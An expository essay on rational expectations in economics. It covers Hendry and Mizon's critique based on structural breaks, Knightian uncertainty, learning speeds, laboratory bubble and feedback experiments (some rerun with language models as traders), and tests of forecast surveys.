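The conditional expectation is the average outcome given everything one knows. If distributions stay the same, it is right on average and no other forecast has a smaller average squared error. Hendry and Mizon (2010), in *On the Mathematical Basis of Inter-temporal Optimization*, show that an unforeseen shift destroys both properties, an argument they extended in a 2014 article. Suppose that a variable fluctuates around an average with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the average moves by $\Delta$ between today and tomorrow. A forecaster who uses today's average is off by $\Delta$ on average. If she adds a correction $d$ to her forecast, her mean squared error is

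$$\sigma^2 + (\Delta - d)^2$$

This is smaller than the uncorrected error whenever $d$ has the same sign as $\Delta$ and is less than twice its size. Likewise, in the crop market, any forecast between 40 and 60 would have been more accurate than 40 after the shift. Farmers who forecast 59 would have sold at 45.5 and missed by 13.5 instead of 15.

Nobody knows $\Delta$ just before the break, so the proof doesn't supply a better forecast at that point. The more serious problem comes afterwards, because a model with a built-in equilibrium keeps forecasting a return to the old one. Suppose that inflation each year is 1 per cent plus half of the previous year's inflation, so that it settles at 2 per cent. If the 1 per cent then becomes 2 per cent, inflation rises to 3, 3.5 and 3.75 per cent over the first three years and approaches 4 per cent. An economist who puts the first year's 3 per cent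 into the old equation forecasts 2.5 per cent for the next year, 2.25 for the year after and about 2 for ten years on. These forecasts are too low by 1, 1.5 and about 2 percentage points. Assuming that inflation will stay at 3 per cent gives errors of only 0.5, 0.75 and about 1 point.

So a rule with no economics in it beats an equation that was exactly right until the break. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, infers that sensible people would use such robust rules. He adds that people need not change these rules when policy changes, so the Lucas critique would have little force. That second claim goes too far. If a government raises inflation by one percentage point every year, people who expect last year's inflation will guess one point too low every year, and they will eventually start adding a point. The policy will then have changed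 their rule, as Lucas argued.

The same shift can explain why fund managers reported several losses in a row during the financial crisis, each of a size that their models treated as nearly impossible. Hendry (2017) points out in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics* that such a run in one direction is very unlikely to be bad luck. If the average has fallen by five standard deviations, an ordinary day looks like a five-standard-deviation loss to anyone still using the old average.

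Hendry and Mizon argue that an unforeseen shift invalidates the derivation of DSGE models, because the models' equations come from plans that use conditional expectations and the law of iterated expectations. They call the models "intrinsically non-structural", meaning that their parameters will not stay fixed when the economy changes. On this argument, the Lucas critique, which macroeconomists had used to reject an older generation of models, applies to DSGE models too.

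Some breaks are harmful because they do so little damage to forecasts that they are hard to detect. In 1,000 simulations of a two-variable economy over 120 periods, Hendry reversed the sign of almost every coefficient linking the variables halfway through, while keeping both averages at zero. Even at its most powerful, a standard test detected the change in fewer than a quarter of the runs. A model fitted to the whole period would have passed most checks, yet its estimates of how each variable responds to a shock sometimes matched the first half and sometimes the second. Because the responses in the two halves mostly had opposite signs, an economist using that model for policy could have recommended the opposite of what was needed.

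### What a defender can answer

Rational expectations are accurate on average over everything that might happen, whereas Hendry and Mizon measure accuracy when a break does happen. Suppose farmers know that demand will be $150 - 2p$ with a 10 per cent chance and $120 - 2p$ otherwise. The rational forecast of the price is then 41. In nine seasons out of ten the price is 39.5 and the forecast is 1.5 too high, while in the tenth the price is 54.5 and the forecast is 13.5 too low. These errors average to zero, so a large error after a break is not in itself evidence against rational expectations.

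This answer works only if the 10 per cent exists and farmers know it. Hendry and Mizon state the corresponding condition for their own result, that no higher-level process explains all the changes. Much of the dispute is about whether economists should assume such a process.

A defender can also point out, as Hendry and Mizon do, that the law of iterated expectations still holds within any one person's beliefs at one time. The merchant's spring plan was coherent, and when the weather pattern changed she could make another. Macroeconomists often model a crisis this way, as a single surprise that nobody in the model thought possible, after which everyone makes a new plan. The derivation is then valid before the surprise and after it. But the assumption that everyone understands the new situation at once is doubtful. If they did, the model's forecasts would be accurate again after one period.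 The price in the crop market would be 50 from the second season onwards, whereas the copying farmers are still getting 47.5.

Hendry compares the theorems about expectations with Euclid's proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, a result that doesn't hold for a triangle on a globe. But Euclid's geometry is accurate enough over short distances, like Friedman's formula for a falling ball. For an economic model, the equivalent of distance is the length of the forecast relative to the usual time between breaks.

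Lucas would have thought much of this beside the point. *Lucas on the Relationship between Theory and Ideology* (De Vroey, 2011) quotes an unpublished note in which Lucas says that one can ask whether expectations are rational in a particular model of the American economy, but not whether Americans have rational expectations. For Lucas, a model was an artificial economy that imitates the real one, and a critic had to show that the imitation misleads. Proving that distributions shift does not show this. But the rational-expectations version of the crop market does mislead about the first few seasons after a break, and about every season after it if farmers do not learn.

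In *Understanding Business Cycles* (1977), Lucas also wrote that Muth's hypothesis would most likely be useful for fairly well-defined events that recur, which is Knight's category of risk. He did not think it applied where nobody can guess which past frequencies are relevant, and he expected economic reasoning to be of no value there. He thought the hypothesis applied to business cycles as far as they can be treated as repeated instances of much the same event. But Friedman, in a passage that SUERF reproduces, rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty and proposed to treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

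By Lucas's own test, then, a model of ordinary recessions is fairly reliable, since the United States has had many of them. But even if the model fits those recessions well, that is not a good reason to trust its forecast of the economy after an unprecedented change.

An economist can try to extend the limit by modeling the breaks as switches between regimes with fixed odds. Frydman and Goldberg (2015), in *A New Rational Expectations Hypothesis*, doubt that this works, because economists estimate the odds with hindsight. They cite a 1990 study by Charles Engel and James Hamilton, who fitted such a model to exchange rates and concluded that the market had not understood the switching in advance. Graciela Kaminsky found in 1993 that the odds of switching change when a new chair takes over the Federal Reserve. Even if investors were doing their best with too few switches to learn from, as a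 defender could argue, their expectations were not yet rational in Muth's sense.

### Combining Knight with Muth

Frydman and his co-authors keep Muth's idea that expectations should agree with the economist's model, but drop the assumption that the model has a single distribution for the future. Frydman and Tabor (2022) call this the Knight-Muth hypothesis in *Muth's Hypothesis Under Knightian Uncertainty*. The parameters of their model can move only within an interval, as in the model of company earnings by Frydman, Johansen and colleagues, so their model implies a set of distributions for future inflation. They represent people's expectations by one distribution from this set, and people may switch to another when they come to see the economy differently.

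In the crop market, suppose the 120 in the demand equation may be anything from 105 to 165 next season. Price forecasts from 35 to 55 are then all consistent with the model. If demand turns out to be $120 - 2p$, the price will be 42.5 if farmers had forecast 35, and 32.5 if they had forecast 55. Expectations therefore have an independent influence on the price, unlike in Muth's version, where the model allows only one forecast. Frydman and Tabor see room here for psychology, since optimism can move farmers from one reasonable forecast to another without making them irrational.

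The weakness is that the model rules out much less. Across all the combinations of demand and forecast, the price could lie anywhere from 25 to 65. Frydman and Goldberg accept that a model that allows everything predicts nothing, and they restrict theirs enough to predict direction, for example that share prices rise with company earnings over long periods. Such predictions are useful to someone deciding on a policy, but not to someone who needs to know how much a pension fund will hold in forty years.

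*Rational Expectations Under Knightian Uncertainty*, in which Tabor explains the approach to a wider audience, clarifies that a change can be unforeseeable even if people imagined or guessed at it. Many people expected artificial intelligence to alter the economy, but nobody can use the record of earlier inventions to work out the odds of the different ways it might do so. The economy also doesn't change all the time, because if it did, economists would find no stable patterns in the data.

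### How long learning takes

George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja, who developed much of the modern theory of learning in macroeconomics, defend rational expectations as something people can learn. They say agents should be "about as smart as (good) economists", and the people in their models estimate a forecasting rule from past data and update it as new data come in. If the environment stays stationary for long enough, the rule can converge on the rational forecast.

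When people forecast by averaging past prices, this happens if and only if the actual price rises by less than one unit when everybody raises the forecast by one. In the crop market the price falls by half a unit, so averaging works. It also works for the farmers whose strong response to price made the swings grow under copying, because it damps those swings.

Convergence can still take a very long time. Suppose farmers have seen forty seasons at a price of 40 and forecast the next price as the average of all past prices. After the shift in demand, their forecast takes 24 seasons to get halfway from 40 to 50, and about 145 to get within 1 of 50. A longer stable period before the shift would slow them further, because each new price would count for less in the average.

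Farmers can learn faster by giving recent prices more weight, but then they also react to noise. Suppose random events move the price by 4 in a typical season. Farmers with rational expectations typically misforecast the price by 4, and farmers who expect the last price to repeat misforecast it by 8. Farmers who move their forecast a fifth of the way towards the latest price are typically off by 4.3, and when demand shifts, they close half the gap to the new rational forecast in two seasons. This supports the defence of rational-expectations models, since an ordinary habit gets close to the rational forecast within a few years. But farmers would have to know how often demand shifts, and by how much, to pick the best weight.

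Markets correct themselves much more slowly when high expectations raise the price. Suppose the price of a share is 2.5 plus 0.95 times the price that investors expect next year, so the equilibrium is 50. If all investors expect 40, the price is 40.5, which gives them very little reason to think they are wrong. Investors who move their expectation a fifth of the way towards the latest price each year take 69 years to get halfway to 50. Investors who expect the average of all past prices get halfway only when their price record is about a million times ($2^{20}$) as long as it was at the start.

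The motive to learn can also be weak. If growing $q$ tonnes costs $q^2/2$, a farmer's best plan is to plant as many tonnes as the expected price. A farmer who expects a price of 40 plants 40 tonnes, and earns 1,400 if the price turns out to be 55. With a perfect forecast the profit would have been 1,512.5, or 8 per cent more. The loss from a forecasting error rises with the square of the error, so an error of 5 instead of 15 would lose the farmer only a ninth as much. Lucas and Prescott expected people to correct forecasting errors because errors are costly. This is true of large errors, but small ones may last for years.

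All this assumes that the environment stays the same while people learn. Frydman and Tabor provide some evidence on how long it does, using a search algorithm to look for shifts in a simple equation for American inflation from 1969 to early 2022. They found nine shifts in its two parameters between the spring of 1972 and the start of 1983, then none until 2007. People would have had time to learn a great deal in those 24 years, but hardly any between the earlier shifts. The count is probably too high, because a few of the periods between shifts last a single quarter and look more like unusual observations. But a constant equation fits badly, because it implies that inflation fluctuated around 3.6 per cent throughout, whereas the equation with shifts has it fluctuating around nearly 11 per cent in 1980 and 2.5 per cent from 1983 to 2006. Shifts in average growth, which matter most for a forecast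 fifty years ahead, are even harder to notice.

In *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, Bouchaud (2026), a physicist who also works in finance, accepts that learning may lead to rational expectations in principle but asks whether it does so on time scales that matter. He also describes cases with more than one possible outcome. For example, if people visit a restaurant only when they expect a crowd, it fills when everybody expects it to be full and stays empty when everybody expects it to be empty. Both forecasts are rational, and which one people hold depends only on the restaurant's history. Bouchaud describes his own models as plausible scenarios, for which he has no decisive evidence yet.

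Frydman and Goldberg (2013), in *The Contingent Expectations Hypothesis*, make a more basic objection to the learning defence, that an economist who writes down a learning rule has decided in advance how people will come to understand the economy. They draw on Karl Popper's argument that if knowledge really grows, nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. This doesn't seem to me a good enough reason to give up learning rules, since an economist can describe how farmers respond to prices without foreseeing every new idea they will have. But it is a reason against using the same rule for decades, since people are likely to find better ones in that time.

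### Two meanings of "ergodic"

Paul Davidson, a follower of Keynes, made an objection close to Knight's in statistical terms. A process is ergodic if the average over one very long record equals the average over everything that could happen at a given moment, so someone who watches it for long enough can learn the odds. Davidson argued that economies are non-ergodic, so even a very long record does not reveal the odds of what comes next. His position is more radical than that of Hendry and Mizon, who think economists can model the periods between breaks and correct their forecasts after each break.

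The physicist Ole Peters uses the word "non-ergodic" for a problem that arises even when everybody knows the odds and they never change. One example is a bet that raises your wealth by 50 per cent on heads and cuts it by 40 per cent on tails, for an average gain of 5 per cent a round. A player who starts with $100, wins once and loses once has $90, whichever comes first, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. If a very large group each started with $100, their average wealth after 100 rounds would be about $13,000, but the typical member would have about 50 cents. Roughly one player in seven would be ahead. Peters argued that economists had gone wrong by averaging over possible outcomes when people live through only one sequence of them.

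Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied in 2020 that the standard theory of choice under risk doesn't assume ergodicity. It averages the satisfaction that people get from each outcome, and satisfaction need not rise in proportion to money. If it rises with the logarithm of wealth, as in the example of Ann and Bob, the bet changes it by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.6 \approx -0.053$$

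The player turns down the bet, and the figure is a loss of about 5 per cent a round, the same as Peters calculates. A rational-agent model can therefore accommodate his point without changing its assumptions about expectations. Modelling a whole population as one average household for fifty years can still mislead, because average wealth can rise the whole time while most people get poorer.

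## Laboratory experiments on markets and mistakes

Defenders of rational expectations often claim that individual mistakes cancel, so that a market behaves as if everyone in it were rational. Few claim that each person forecasts well. If a hundred farmers forecast a price, each is typically off by 10, and their mistakes are unconnected, the average forecast is typically off by only 1.

But if all hundred farmers heard the same radio forecast and it was 5 too high, their average would be 5 too high. For errors to cancel, people also have to respond equally to mistakes in either direction. Suppose half the farmers in Muth's crop market expect a price of 30 and plant 15 tonnes, while the other half expect 50 and would plant 25 tonnes but have land for only 22.5. The forecasts average 40, and that forecast would come true if everyone held it, but the price comes out at 41.25. Haltiwanger and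 Waldman (1989), in *Rational Expectations in the Aggregate*, point out that economists defend rational expectations as a claim about averages but then build models in which each agent's expectations are right. They find that the two versions typically lead to systematically different outcomes.

### What budgets and trading rules do on their own

In 1962 Gary Becker, a Chicago economist, argued that some of the best-known results in economics don't require people to be rational. If a shopper has 40 a month for onions and rice and splits it at random, on average 20 goes on onions, which buys 20 kilos at a price of 1 and 10 kilos at a price of 2. *Becker Irrational Behavior*, Gangotena's small simulation of the argument, explains that Becker also considered shoppers who buy out of habit. A shopper who always buys 30 kilos of onions can afford at most 20 after the price doubles. Demand falls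 as the price rises because shoppers have limited money, however they make their decisions.

Becker's defence is clever, but it proves less than economists need. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), a blog post that calls his paper brilliant, objects that it is strange to keep an assumption the results don't need. It adds that budgets depend on institutions, so different institutions could produce different economics. For example, a shopper with a new credit card need not buy fewer onions this month. Israel Kirzner replied to Becker in 1962 that somebody in a market has to act purposefully for prices to reach equilibrium, and an essay on Econlib adds that Becker's argument works only for constraints that directly limit what people can choose.

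That matters over long horizons. If the couple aged 45 spend a random share of each year's pay, news that their pension will be 12,000 rather than 20,000 doesn't change this year's budget, so their saving doesn't respond until they retire. Becker's argument supports the claim that people buy fewer onions when onions cost more, but not a model's claims about how people react today to what they expect in twenty years.

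Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested the idea in a simulated auction. Their traders were programs that made random bids and offers, except that no buyer could pay more than the good was worth to her and no seller could accept less than his cost. Efficiency means the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders obtain. If two buyers value a good at 10 and 6, and two sellers can supply it at 4 and 8, the best outcome is for only the first buyer and first seller to trade, for a gain of 6. If the first buyer instead trades with the second seller, and the second buyer with the first seller, each trade gains 2, for a total of 4 and an efficiency of 67 per cent. Gode and Sunder's random traders achieved close to 100 per cent.

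Later researchers have been less impressed by this result. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates it and traces it to a previously unnoticed detail of the trading rules. Critics also dispute that prices in the simulations settle at the equilibrium, even though the goods mostly end up with the right people. And the traders never had to forecast anything, because each knew what the good was worth to them and had no reason to consider reselling it.

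### Bubbles in an asset of known value

Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988), in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, let people trade shares they could resell. Each share paid a random dividend at the end of each of 15 periods (30 in some sessions), and everyone knew the odds. With 15 periods and an average dividend of 0.24, for example, a share is worth 3.60 at the start, and its value falls by 0.24 each period to zero. Traders therefore had hardly any reason to disagree about what a share was worth. Yet in 14 of the 22 experiments, the price rose well above that value and then crashed.

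A trader can know that a share is worth 3.60 and still pay 4, hoping to sell it at 5. Smith and colleagues found that prices rose after periods in which bids far outnumbered offers. When bids and offers were in balance, the price tended to fall by about one average dividend, in line with the fall in the share's value.

Bubbles became less common as traders gained experience, which is the best evidence in this experiment for defenders of rational-agent models. The market's rules matter too, since bubbles did not appear in later sessions where traders could sell shares they did not own but could not buy with borrowed money.

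### One equilibrium price, two kinds of feedback

These experiments don't explain why people's mistakes cancel in some markets and not in others. In February 2003 a group at the University of Amsterdam ran an experiment to isolate one possible reason. *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) reports the results, and the working paper *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004) describes the design in detail. The researchers divided 78 participants, mostly students of economics and related subjects, into thirteen groups of six. For 50 rounds each participant forecast the next price, earning up to half a euro a round for accuracy. They saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not the other participants' forecasts or the equations that set the price.

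Six groups were in a market like Muth's, with negative feedback: a higher expected price leads to more production and so to a lower actual price. The other seven were in an asset market with positive feedback, where a higher expected price raises demand and so raises the actual price. Writing $\bar p^e$ for the group's average forecast, the two prices were

$$p = \tfrac{20}{21}\,(123 - \bar p^e) + \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad p = \tfrac{20}{21}\,(\bar p^e + 3) + \varepsilon$$

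The random term $\varepsilon$ had a standard deviation of 0.5. A forecast of 60 comes true in both markets, and the feedback is equally strong in both but opposite in sign.

Suppose that all six participants forecast 70. With negative feedback the price is about 50.5, so they have all missed by nearly 20 and earn nothing. With positive feedback the price is about 69.5. They have missed by less than the typical random shock and earn more than 99 per cent of the maximum. Both groups made the same mistake about the equilibrium, but the second has almost no way of noticing. If everyone then moves their forecast halfway towards each new price, and we leave out the random shocks, prices go like this:

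| Round | Price with negative feedback | Price with positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 69.5 |
| 2 | 59.8 | 69.3 |
| 10 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| 50 | 60.0 | 62.9 |

The participants in Amsterdam behaved broadly in line with the arithmetic. With negative feedback, prices swung widely for a few rounds and then settled near 60, in most groups well before the tenth round. With positive feedback, participants usually agreed after a single round, but on the wrong price. The price drifted slowly above and below 60, and in two of the seven groups it mostly stayed above. One person's occasional wild forecast did little harm under negative feedback but could set off a new swing under positive feedback. Earnings were close to the maximum in nearly every group under both kinds of feedback.

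So the participants in the asset market were excellent at forecasting the next price, even though the price was far from the asset's value. An economist who checked only their forecasts would find little wrong with them.

The equations alone do not produce this difference. If everyone expected the last price to repeat, the gap from 60 would take about 14 rounds to halve in either market, though under negative feedback the price would jump back and forth across 60. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) saw something close to this when they reran the experiment with language models instead of people. Under negative feedback, GPT-3.5 mostly copied recent prices, and its markets took about 25 rounds to settle. Markets with the newer GPT-4 took 10 to 15.

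People converge faster because they abandon a rule that keeps failing. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that, in the human data, participants in the positive-feedback markets added on average about two-thirds of the latest price change to their forecast, while those in the negative-feedback markets added nothing. If everyone expects a rise to continue and that pushes the price up, the forecast will usually be right. In a crop market, the same forecast would bring the price down. *Evolutionary selection of expectations in positive and negative feedback markets* (2010) gives a similar explanation of the Amsterdam results, in which people choose among simple forecasting rules according to how well each has been working.

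Long-lived assets have positive feedback because, as with the share in the previous section, most of what a buyer gets back is the resale price. With interest at 5 per cent a period, as in the Amsterdam asset market, the feedback is about 0.95. If 5 per cent is the annual rate and the periods are months, it rises to about 0.996, and traders who all expect a price 10 above the asset's value will be wrong by only 0.04. The price of a house, land or a share can therefore stay far from its value for a long time without anyone making a forecast error large enough to worry about. A rational-expectations model usually sets the price equal to the value throughout. Any long-run projection that uses the model's prices, such as a projection of people's retirement wealth, depends on that assumption.

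### A few naive forecasters

*Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1985) showed that whether professionals who know better can make a real market behave as rational-agent models predict depends on whether people gain by acting differently from one another or by acting alike.

Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two identical roads. If 200 always take the first road out of habit and the other 800 watch the traffic, 300 of the watchful drivers take the first road and 500 take the second, so each road carries 500 cars. The watchful drivers cancel the effect of the others' habit. But when people gain by acting alike, those who watch what others do are best off going along with those who don't.

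The Amsterdam asset market gives an idea of how strong the effect can be. Let a share $n$ of forecasters always expect 70, and let everyone else know this and forecast the price perfectly. Solving the positive-feedback equation, without the random term, gives

$$p - 60 = \frac{20n}{1+20n}\,(70-60)$$

With positive feedback, the price is 65 if 5 per cent of the forecasters are naive. That is halfway from 60 to their mistaken forecast of 70. One naive forecaster in a group of six raises the price to 67.7. The perfect forecasters do not correct this, because to be accurate they must predict the price that the naive ones have helped to produce. With negative feedback, the same 5 per cent would move the price only from 60 to 59.75.

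In Rosemarie Nagel's guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all the players are rational and know that the others are, they all pick 0. In Nagel's 1995 experiments, first-time players averaged about 37, so the winning number was about 24, and anyone who followed the theory and picked 0 lost. The averages fell when the same people played again. Moll cites the game as evidence that beliefs are furthest from rational in unfamiliar settings.

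### Changing the market midway

The rules stayed fixed throughout all these markets, but Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran changed them during an experiment published in 2001. Groups of four players acted as firms setting prices, and each firm's earnings depended on its own price and the average price of the others. Midway through the session, the experimenters cut the money supply by two-thirds and told all the players. A rational-expectations model with flexible prices predicts that every firm would immediately cut its price by two-thirds, in which case nobody would have lost anything.

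Prices fell slowly, especially when players saw their earnings in money terms rather than adjusted for the price level. Much of the delay came from what players expected of each other. A player willing to cut a price by two-thirds has no reason to do so while expecting the other three to hold back. When the experimenters replaced the other three with programs that adjusted at once, and each remaining player knew this, much of the delay disappeared.

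In a second study, published in 2008, Fehr and Tyran compared this kind of market with one in which a firm does best by raising its price when others lower theirs. Adjustment was extremely quick in the second market, although the participants were no more rational. People can therefore adjust to a structural break that everyone hears about and understands almost at once in one market and slowly in another. The speed depends as much on the market as on the people, so an economist cannot assume one speed of relearning for the whole economy.

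Even a small change in a task can alter how people reason. In a Wisconsin experiment, subjects worked on a probability puzzle based on six balls, then on a version based on seven. Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether concluded in 1999 that the subjects appeared to use different decision rules in the two versions. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) reanalyzes the choices of the 79 subjects and treats the switch as a small policy change. It estimates a model from their choices in the first version and tries to predict their choices in the second.

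### Language models as traders

Running a market with people is expensive, so researchers have recently filled experimental markets with language models, which they can run many times, but the results conflict. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put several models into a market of the kind Smith and colleagues designed. The models priced the asset near its value and hardly produced bubbles. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) tried fourteen models in a similar market, where a share was worth 14 throughout. Their models expected recent price rises to continue, and bubbles formed. The bubbles were smaller when instructions discouraged such habits and larger when instructions encouraged them.

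*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison with people. It recreates a harsher asset market that the Amsterdam group ran with human participants and published in 2008. The asset was again worth 60, but participants had to forecast two periods ahead, and the experimenters accepted no forecast above 1,000, a limit that participants learned about only if they hit it. Five of the six human groups produced bubbles, and prices peaked on average at about 790. Rational expectations allow one kind of bubble, in which the excess over 60 grows by exactly 5 per cent a round, so each buyer earns the going rate of interest. Four of the five human bubbles grew significantly faster than that.

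Saxena and colleagues tested fifteen models, each in groups of six copies of the same model. Five produced bubbles, though one did so in only 40 per cent of its runs. Seven produced no bubbles but made biased forecasts. Only three (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash) stayed at or very near 60, as the usual rational-expectations solution requires.

Then the researchers mixed six different models in one market: two that form bubbles on their own, two that stay near 60 and two in between. About half of the 50 runs with this set-up produced a bubble. In 12 per cent of the runs, the first 25 rounds were fairly calm before the bubble came. A rational-expectations model of those markets would have looked good if judged only on the first 25 rounds.

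The two good models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, did not stabilise the market when each traded with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a smaller model that forms bubbles. Each started by forecasting 60 but switched to following the trend when those forecasts earned less than they could have. Gemini 3 Flash also tried to work out what the others would forecast. It earned an average of 536 points a round, out of a possible 1,300, against 388 for the copies of Qwen3-14B, and the bubbles were shorter and sharper than when only Qwen3-14B traded. This matches Haltiwanger and Waldman's result, in which a sophisticated trader profits from the others' mistakes and makes the price less accurate.

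Some of the models had evidently been trained on descriptions of the original experiment. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, sometimes referred to the price equation, which it had not been given. Saxena and colleagues found no signs of this in Qwen3-14B, the model whose markets most resembled the human ones, and none of the models had learned how high prices rose in the human bubbles.

Henning and colleagues and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues both found that language models' strategies varied less than people's, which is another reason to doubt that the models can stand in for people. Mistakes cancel out only if traders make different ones, so a market of language models is a poor test of how well mistakes would cancel out among people.

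### What fifty rounds leave out

Some features of the laboratory favour rational expectations. Participants learn the price a moment after forecasting it and get paid for accuracy, and the equilibrium stays at 60 for all 50 rounds. A couple saving for retirement has none of these advantages. If prices stay away from the equilibrium even in a laboratory, there is little reason to expect them to come closer to it in a market where it moves every few years.

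Other features of the experiments make rational expectations less likely than in real markets. A student who forecast perfectly for 50 rounds in the Amsterdam experiment would have made 25 euros, while a pension fund can lose millions through bad forecasts and can hire people to improve them. One careless forecast also moves the price much more in a group of six than it would among thousands. Traders in Smith and colleagues' markets improved with practice, and professionals have had much more of it. But Anita Kopányi-Peuker and Matthias Weber found in 2021 that bubbles came back even among experienced participants. Over forty years, newcomers also replace a market's experienced traders.

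A laboratory round also doesn't correspond to a fixed length of time in the real world. Negative-feedback markets settled within ten rounds, which would be up to ten years if each round represents a harvest, and perhaps centuries if it represents a generation's choice of how much to save. A session of a few hours cannot show which of these applies, or how people would behave after a change that made their earlier experience useless.

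The most important difference between these experiments and real markets may be that the experimenters chose how strongly expected prices affected actual prices and kept that feedback constant. In a real housing market, people who expect higher prices bid more now, but builders who expect them also build more houses, which lowers prices some years later. Suppose that raising the expected price by 1 raises the actual price by 0.95 over one year, but by only 0.65 over ten years because of new building. If everyone expects a price that is 10 too high, their error is only 0.5 at first but 3.5 once the houses are finished, which is harder to overlook. For goods that people can produce more of, the rational-expectations price could therefore be a better guide over long horizons than from year to year. This correction doesn't apply to land in the middle of a city, because nobody can make more of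 it.

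## Surveys of what people expect

Nobody outside a laboratory knows the right price of a house or a government bond, so economists test expectations by comparing people's forecasts with what then happened. Many use the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs. Every quarter, about forty forecasters anonymously predict inflation, growth, interest rates and other figures for the current quarter and the next four.

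Under rational expectations with full information, nothing that people know when they make a forecast should predict its error. If something a forecaster knew in January predicted the error in her January forecast, she could have used it to correct the forecast. Full information means seeing the latest data and knowing how the economy works, down to the numbers in its equations. Professional forecasters come close to seeing all the latest data, but nobody knows the economy that well.

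### Errors and revisions

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, examined whether a change in a forecast predicts its error. Write $F_t\,y_{t+h}$ for the forecast that people make in quarter $t$ of, say, inflation $h$ quarters later. The regression is

$$y_{t+h} - F_t\,y_{t+h} = \alpha + \beta\,\left(F_t\,y_{t+h} - F_{t-1}\,y_{t+h}\right) + u_{t+h}$$

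The left side is the forecast error, and the bracket is how much people have revised their forecast since the previous quarter. Under rational expectations with full information, $\beta$ is zero. If $\beta$ is positive, then after forecasters raise their forecast, inflation tends to come out higher than the new forecast, so they did not raise it enough. Economists call this underreaction, and a negative $\beta$ indicates overreaction.

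For the average forecast of American inflation, $\beta$ was about 1.2. When the average forecast rose by 1 point, inflation typically came out 1.2 points above the new forecast, so forecasters had made less than half of the revision needed.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko argued that their result is consistent with rational forecasters who do not always see the news. Suppose that each quarter a share $\lambda$ of forecasters miss the news, while the rest see it and forecast rationally. The average forecast then adjusts only partly to the news, and $\beta$ equals $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. A value of 1.2 implies that about 45 per cent of forecasters update each quarter, or that each updates every six or seven months on average. That seems odd for people whose job is to follow the news.

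The average forecast can also underreact because forecasters have different information. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the regression on 22 series of forecasts and found that the average mostly underreacted, while individual forecasters mostly overreacted.

Individual forecasters can overreact to news while their average forecast underreacts, because each uses only her own information. Suppose inflation is normally 2 per cent, and each forecaster has a private clue about next year's figure that is half signal and half noise. A rational forecaster whose clue points to 3 should forecast 2.5. If she overreacts by half, she forecasts 2.75, and inflation will on average come out 0.25 below that. Her revision was 0.75, so her $\beta$ is $-\tfrac13$. Now suppose inflation does rise to 3. The noise cancels out across forecasters, so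 their average clue is 3 and their average forecast is 2.75. That is 0.25 too low, so $\beta$ for the average is $+\tfrac13$.

Bordalo and colleagues explain the overreaction with a psychological theory, diagnostic expectations, in which people exaggerate the chance of whatever the latest news has made more likely. They estimate that forecasts respond about 50 per cent more strongly to news than rational forecasts would.

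Economists disagree about these facts. Jeff Fuhrer, in a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that individuals significantly underreact in three surveys, including the Philadelphia survey. The coefficient for the average forecast also changes over time. In *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, Tabor describes work with Frydman that estimates this coefficient for inflation forecasts at 1.117 in the 1970s and 0.072 in 1980–2019, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they used the data to determine the dates of the changes, the coefficient was significantly positive only from the spring of 1972 to early 1974. Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, found similar instability in the coefficients of individual forecasters.

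A fixed psychological bias should produce a steadier coefficient than that. Frydman and Tabor interpret the instability as a sign that people face unforeseeable change, but it doesn't show this by itself. Tabor also mentions work by Ina Hajdini and André Kurmann on economies that switch between regimes with known odds, where even fully informed forecasters can make predictable errors. In the earlier example of such an economy, a rational household expects growth of 2.7 per cent in good times. As long as the good times last, growth is 3 per cent and the forecast is 0.3 percentage points too low every year, so an economist who studies only those years will find a bias.

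### Investors who expect high returns

Share prices are a harder case for rational expectations. Suppose a share pays a dividend of 4 that will grow by 3 per cent a year. At a price of 100, the buyer earns 7 per cent a year, 4 from the dividend and 3 from growth. If the price doubles but the outlook for dividends does not change, a new buyer earns only 5 per cent. In standard models with rational expectations, the price is higher because investors have become content with a lower return and know they will get one.

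In a 2014 paper, Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer compared these models with investors' answers in six sources of survey data from 1963 to 2011. Investors expected high returns after prices had risen, when the models implied low returns, and the returns that followed tended to be poor.

Learning can account for part of this. An investor who has seen several good years might raise her estimate of dividend growth from 3 to 5 per cent. If she still wants a return of 7 per cent, she will pay 200 for the share, and she will be disappointed if growth goes back to 3. But she expected the usual 7 per cent return, whereas the investors Greenwood and Shleifer studied expected more than usual. They seem to have extrapolated the price itself, as the participants did in the Amsterdam asset market.

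### Rational forecasters who fail the tests

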